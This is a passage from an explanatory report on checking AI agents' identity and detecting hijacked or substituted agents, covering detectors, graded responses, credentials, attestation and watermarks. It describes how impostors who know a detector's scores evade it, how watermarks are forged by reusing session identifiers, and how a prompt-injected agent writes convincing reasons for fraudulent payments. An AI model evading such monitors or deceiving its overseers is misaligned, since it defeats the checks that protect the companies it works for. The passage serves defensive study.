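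As with the limit on false alarms, each group also needs at least 59 independent attempts, all unsuccessful, to show that at most 5% of impostors pass. Fifty-nine attempts with one tuned model are not independent, because they measure only how well that model was tuned.

The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Impostor | Attempts | Passed the check | Passed and reached the goal |
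|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no effort | 200 | 4 (2%) | 4 (2%) |
| Knows the agent's behavior | 60 | 15 (25%) | 12 (20%) |
| Also knows the detector's score | 60 | 42 (70%) | 24 (40%) |

Pooling the three groups would give a false accept rate of 19%, which doesn't describe any of them and depends on how many attempts the company made with each. If any reseller can download the detector and practice against it, the company should plan for the 70% rate.

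## Responding to an alarm and combining it with other proof of identity

Most alarms from a behavioral detector are too uncertain to justify shutting an agent down, but many justify holding a payment until a person confirms it. Cryptographic credentials and attestation can establish some facts better than behavior can, such as which key signed a request or which model produced a reply. However, an agent that follows an attacker's instructions can pass both checks. A watermark in an agent's choices can link a log to its owner, but it alters the agent's behavior and does not detect hijacking. Several organizations recommend behavioral baselines for agents, yet there seem to be no published false alarm rates from deployed products.

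### Matching the response to the evidence

Suppose an alarm is true with probability p and a successful hijack costs H. A response prevents the loss but costs C if the agent turns out to be genuine. It is worth using if pH > (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (C + H).

If a hijack costs the purchasing company $5,000, its options might look like this (the other costs are invented):

| Response | Effect on a genuine agent | Cost of a false alarm | Worthwhile if p exceeds |
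|---|---|---|---|
| Record the alarm and continue | None | Almost nothing | Always, but it prevents no loss |
| Ask a person to confirm the payment | Delays one payment | $50 | 1% |
| Remove permission to pay or edit accounts | Leaves invoices unpaid until someone reviews the session | $200 | 4% |
| Pause the agent | Stops all its work | $1,000 | 17% |
| Revoke its credentials | Stops every agent that shares them | $2,000 | 29% |

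At a 2% attack rate, 7.6% of the alarms from Abbasi and colleagues' tool-count detector would be real attacks. An alarm would therefore justify asking for confirmation or narrowing permissions, but not pausing the agent. The potential loss matters as much as the evidence. If the payment were $50,000, a 2% probability of an attack would be enough to justify a pause. The company should still use the mildest response that would prevent the loss, because pausing the agent gains nothing if a person can stop the fraudulent payment.

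*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends another intermediate step, in which the harness simulates tool calls instead of executing them. The company could then see which account the agent would have paid. The survey also recommends preserving the session for investigators while cutting off the agent's credentials and outgoing connections.

Asking a person to confirm a payment works only if they see the right information. A hijacked agent can write a convincing reason for the payment, so the harness should take the account number from the tool call and display it beside the one on file for the supplier. If they differ, the person can phone the supplier on a number that did not come from the invoice.

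*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's plan for graded responses to both people and agents. "Challenges" ask for more evidence, such as a written justification, a touch of a security key or a manager's approval. "Containments" remove some or all access, and in some cases only the security team can restore it. For an agent, the written justification is the weakest challenge because the suspected agent would write it. Touching a security key and getting a manager's approval are stronger challenges because they require a person.

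### The remedy depends on what went wrong

NIST's *Session Management* says a service that detects possible fraud should authenticate the user again, end the session or notify support staff. NIST wrote this guidance for human users. A new login may expose someone who has stolen a person's session, but a hijacked agent still has its keys and would log in again.

| Suspected event | What should help | What would not help |
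|---|---|---|
| Substitution | A stronger identity test, then a move to the vendor's official service | Revoking the agent's access to the payment tool, since the reseller would still serve the cheaper model |
| Credential takeover | Revoking the keys and ending every session that used them | Testing the genuine agent's model |
| Indirect prompt injection | Pausing the agent, undoing the hijacked steps, and restarting without the planted text | Restarting with the same invoice, or with the instruction still in the agent's memory |

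The choice of a stronger identity test should depend on what the company suspects. If the company has an official source of genuine replies, it can use LINEUP to check a suspect reply. If it suspects an intruder with a copied key, it should test the harness first, for example with the probes from Pasquini and colleagues.

Revocation must also be timely. Otsuka and colleagues describe the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, which lets an identity provider notify services as soon as it withdraws access, so they don't have to wait for a token to expire. Connecting behavioral alarms to credential checks, so that a hijacked agent loses access automatically, is still one of their research directions.

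Delaying large transactions gives a revocation time to take effect. In the design from *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, trades above $10,000 wait for 64 blocks on a blockchain, or about 13 minutes. A revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final, so the owner has roughly nine minutes to submit one. The purchasing company could similarly hold its larger payments for an hour, if its detector and staff can respond within that time.

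### Letting a score restrict the agent

*AgentCap* (2026) automates graded responses with a trust score t between 0 and 1. By default, an agent starts at 0.8. A normal call changes the score to

t + 0.01(1 − t),

while an anomalous call multiplies it by 0.7. Three anomalies in a row reduce the score to 0.56, 0.392 and 0.274. The agent loses write access after the second and all its access after the third.

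Revoking an agent's write access only after its flagged calls have executed is too slow to stop a fraudulent payment. A hijacked purchasing agent needs two calls, one to change the supplier's account details and one to pay. Even if the detector flagged both, the money would be gone by the time the agent lost write access.

The score can also punish a genuine agent for the detector's mistakes. If the detector wrongly flags a fraction p of normal calls, the agent's average score settles at

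0.01(1 − p) / [0.01(1 − p) + 0.3p].

A genuine agent's score would hover around 0.77 with a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.52 with 3% and 0.39 with 5%. The last is close to the score at which AgentCap's example agent lost write access. After a single false alarm at 0.8, the agent needs 79 normal calls to recover its score.

*AgentCap* reports a test of 23 configurations, in which the agent lost all access after 1 to 10 anomalies. The one legitimate request in each trial remained authorized. The test confirms that an operator can adjust how quickly the system reacts, but one legitimate request per trial is too few to estimate the false alarm rate over long genuine sessions.

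### Which key signed the request

Better credentials can largely solve the problem of copied keys. *Agent Authenticator*, a design from November 2026, gives an agent a separate key for each service and keeps the keys in secure hardware that doesn't release them. A program outside the agent signs the agent's requests. The harness supplies the service's address from the live connection, so a hijacked model can't obtain a signature for a different address.

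A person first signs a mandate that limits the agent to certain services, actions and dates. The person must also approve each high-risk action, for example on a phone. The approval covers only that action, so an attacker can't reuse it. Each signature includes a counter. If a service receives a count no higher than the last one, it treats the key as cloned and revokes it.

With this design, an intruder couldn't copy the purchasing agent's keys and use them elsewhere. But malicious software on the same machine might request a signature from the signing program. The program is supposed to refuse requests from processes it didn't launch, but an attacker with administrator rights could defeat that check. A prompt injection can also make the agent misuse any service the mandate permits. If the mandate covers invoices, the fraudulent one gets a valid signature unless the company requires a person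 to approve it.

Nobody has built the full system. *Agent Authenticator* estimates that the system would have blocked three of five past incidents and contained the other two, but this is a judgment based on incident reports. The paper also acknowledges that people may tire of approval requests and stop reading them.

The signing program would also keep a log in which each record includes a digest of the previous one, and services would hold copies of the latest digest. This would give a behavioral detector a record of actions that a compromised agent couldn't secretly rewrite.

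*Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) proposes stronger evidence of who authorized an agent: a token that combines a fresh image of the user's face with the agent's identifier and permissions. An identity service can decode the token only if its stored template of that user's face matches the image closely enough. In the best test, the system accepted 96% of genuine matches and no false ones. However, the agent could still be hijacked after a successful match.

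### Which model ran

Attestation can establish which software a remote computer is running. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains how it works for a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that even the computer's operating system can't read or modify. The hardware computes a digest of the code inside and signs it together with a fresh random number from the customer. The customer checks the signature and compares the digest with the expected one.

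*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies this to a model by signing a digest of its weights. If a vendor published the genuine model's digest, the purchasing company could check directly that the right model was running. The system computes the digest once at startup, so the company must also trust the hardware to prevent later changes to the weights.

The check can be quick. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds for an attestation that covered both the main processor and a graphics processor. It is harder to get the provider to run its service on suitable hardware and let customers verify it, since a dishonest reseller has no reason to do so.

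Attestation identifies code but doesn't show that the code is safe. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* notes that the digest is reassuring only if someone has audited the source code and can rebuild the same program from it. Otsuka and colleagues point out that even then, the protected environment will run an agent hijacked by prompt injection.

Signed service records require less of the provider. In *AEX* (2026), a proposal for model services, the vendor signs a statement that links a request to its reply, and any intermediary signs a record of what it changed. A reseller that used another company's cheaper model couldn't produce the claimed vendor's signature for the reply. But the signature doesn't prove which weights the vendor used, so it wouldn't catch a vendor that swapped one of its own models for another.

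A mathematical proof of the computation would be stronger, but *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) puts the overhead at 1,000 to 10,000 times. A one-second computation would then take between 17 minutes and almost three hours.

The same paper identifies a flaw in SVIP, a method that needs less computation. In SVIP, the customer asks for evidence of the model's internal activity after receiving a reply, so the provider can serve a cheap substitute and run the genuine model only when someone asks. The paper fixes this by making the provider commit to a record of the activity before it knows whether the customer will inspect it. A provider that commits to the substitute's activity risks failing a statistical test, and running the genuine model to produce a better record would use up the savings from the substitution.

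A behavioral fingerprint is weaker evidence than any of these. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't establish that two models have the same weights or authenticate the whole path between the customer and the model. But fingerprinting doesn't need the cooperation of the provider, which is the party under suspicion.

### A watermark in the agent's choices

A fingerprint relies on habits an agent already has, while a watermark is a pattern that the agent's owner inserts using a secret key. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAnchor, a method that inserts the pattern into an agent's choice of actions.

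At each step, the model assigns a probability P(a) to every permitted action a. AgentAnchor combines the secret key with a fresh public identifier for the session and a rough classification of what the agent has just observed. From these, it divides the actions into two groups and chooses which group to favor. The new probabilities are

P′(a) = P(a) e^(±λ) / Z,

with a plus sign for the favored group and a minus sign for the other. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and λ sets the strength of the bias. Suppose the purchasing agent is deciding what to read next (the probabilities are invented, and the bias is the strongest that AgentAnchor's settings allow here):

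| Next action | Original probability | Group | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open supplier A's offer | 30% | Favored | 55% |
| Open supplier B's offer | 25% | Other | 4% |
| Open supplier C's offer | 25% | Other | 4% |
| Open the price list | 20% | Favored | 37% |

No single choice reveals the watermark. But someone who has the key and the log can work out which group AgentAnchor favored at each step and calculate how well the agent's choices fit. The verifier then repeats the calculation with M random keys. If r of them fit at least as well as the real key, the p-value is

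p = (1 + r) / (M + 1).

Rahaman and colleagues used 1,999 random keys and required a p-value of 0.001 or less, so at most one random key could fit as well. A log with no watermark would pass at most 0.1% of the time. They tested the method on simulated household tasks and a simulated online shop:

| Task | Evidence | Claimed owner detected | Correct owner identified among 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | One session | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
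| Household | Five sessions combined | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shop | One session | 17 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Shop | Five sessions combined | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

None of the 80 logs without a watermark passed. The shop is more like the purchasing agent's work, but one session there was often not enough, because search queries carried no signal and many sessions had too few usable choices.

The watermark added negligible computing time, with steps taking 4.63 seconds instead of 4.62, but it changed the agent's behavior considerably. In the household tasks, each step that carried a signal shifted an average of 38% of the probability to other actions. Rahaman and colleagues don't claim that a watermarked agent works as well as an ordinary one. The purchasing company could reasonably let a watermark influence the order in which the agent reads offers, but not which account it pays.

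Preventing forgery requires a fresh identifier for each session. In one experiment, an attacker studied 200 watermarked logs and altered 50 others to imitate the pattern. When the key calculation left out the identifier, 41 of the forgeries passed as the owner's. With a fresh identifier, only one did. But when the attacker could reuse identifiers from sessions already observed, 44 passed. A trusted party therefore has to issue the identifiers and make sure nobody reuses them.

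AgentAnchor can't detect whether a prompt injection has hijacked the company's agent, because the agent still has the key and keeps adding the watermark. An intruder without the key shouldn't be able to add it, so a session run entirely by the intruder should fail the test. A session taken over partway through might still pass, because the test looks for the owner's steps and doesn't establish that every step is genuine. When Rahaman and colleagues inserted steps amounting to 20% of each household log, the test still detected the owner in 32 of 50 logs.

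| | Natural fingerprint | Inserted watermark |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier needs | Recordings of genuine behavior | The secret key and a detailed log |
| Control over the agent | Not necessary | Necessary |
| Effect on behavior | None if the observation is passive | Changes some choices |
| How an impostor could pass | By behaving like the genuine agent | By obtaining the key or reusing a session identifier |
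| Meaning of a match | The behavior resembles the template | Someone with the key probably produced at least part of the log |

The purchasing company probably couldn't use AgentAnchor with a rented model. The method needs the model's probability for every permitted action, which Rahaman and colleagues obtained by running a small open model, Gemma 2, on their own hardware.

### Putting a behavioral record into an agent's identity

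Some researchers want an agent's credentials to describe how it normally behaves. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes an identity with four parts: the model, its behavior, its keys and its human owner. In its example, an agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system allows response times to differ from the norm by up to three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A response time of 280 milliseconds triggers an alert, and the owner can then revoke the agent's right to trade.

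The paper proves that this check detects a swapped model if the swap changes at least one monitored measurement by more than its limit. The proof doesn't show how often real swaps change a measurement that much, and the paper reports no experiment. A slow network could also cause the alert, as with the browser fingerprint. The agent also signs its own measurements, so a compromised agent might sign false ones. Records from the harness or the receiving service would be more trustworthy.

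*AgentDID* (2026) puts benchmark results into a signed credential. Its example gives an agent 0.82 for planning and 0.75 for using tools. Such scores could help a company choose an agent, but they describe the agent on the day of the test. The company would have to test the agent again to learn whether the same model is acting now.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* warns that competitors could use a published behavioral record to infer how an agent works. An impostor could also use the record to try to imitate the agent, much as typists did when Tey and colleagues showed them their victims' timings.

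### What deployed products and guidance promise

Otsuka and colleagues surveyed products that find the agents in a company, manage their accounts, issue credentials or judge whether a visiting agent is authorized. They found no single product that covers enrollment, authorization during a session and accountability for behavior. The payments company Block uses a standards-based system of agent credentials in production, which is good evidence that such credentials are practical but not evidence of how well behavioral monitoring works.

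Companies may also monitor less than they think. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, organizations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents, but on average they monitored or secured only 47.1% of their agents.

Official guidance still lacks detail. NIST permits session monitoring but doesn't require it, and its section on monitoring sets no error rate. NIST does require a privacy assessment, which matters if the baseline includes employees' behavior. In February 2026, its cybersecurity center published a concept paper on agent identity that, according to Otsuka and colleagues, contains no implementation guidance. *SoK* is more specific. It recommends a separate baseline for each deployment, covering the agent's mix of tools, call rate, arguments and costs, but gives no measured false alarm rate for this approach.

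Google's *Beyond Zero* is similar. In one of its examples, a person opens 500% more files than their colleagues, and the system could respond with a challenge or containment. Valente and Zalewski give no figures for how often such a rule would stop legitimate work. The closest published result from a production agent is still the TraceAegis test, which included no normal sessions.

Before buying a monitoring product, a company should ask the vendor for the number of false alarms per 1,000 genuine sessions, the share of staged hijacks caught before any money moved, and the results after a model update. These figures should come from independent tests on agents that do similar work. If the vendor doesn't have them, the company can measure them on its own sessions before turning on automatic responses.
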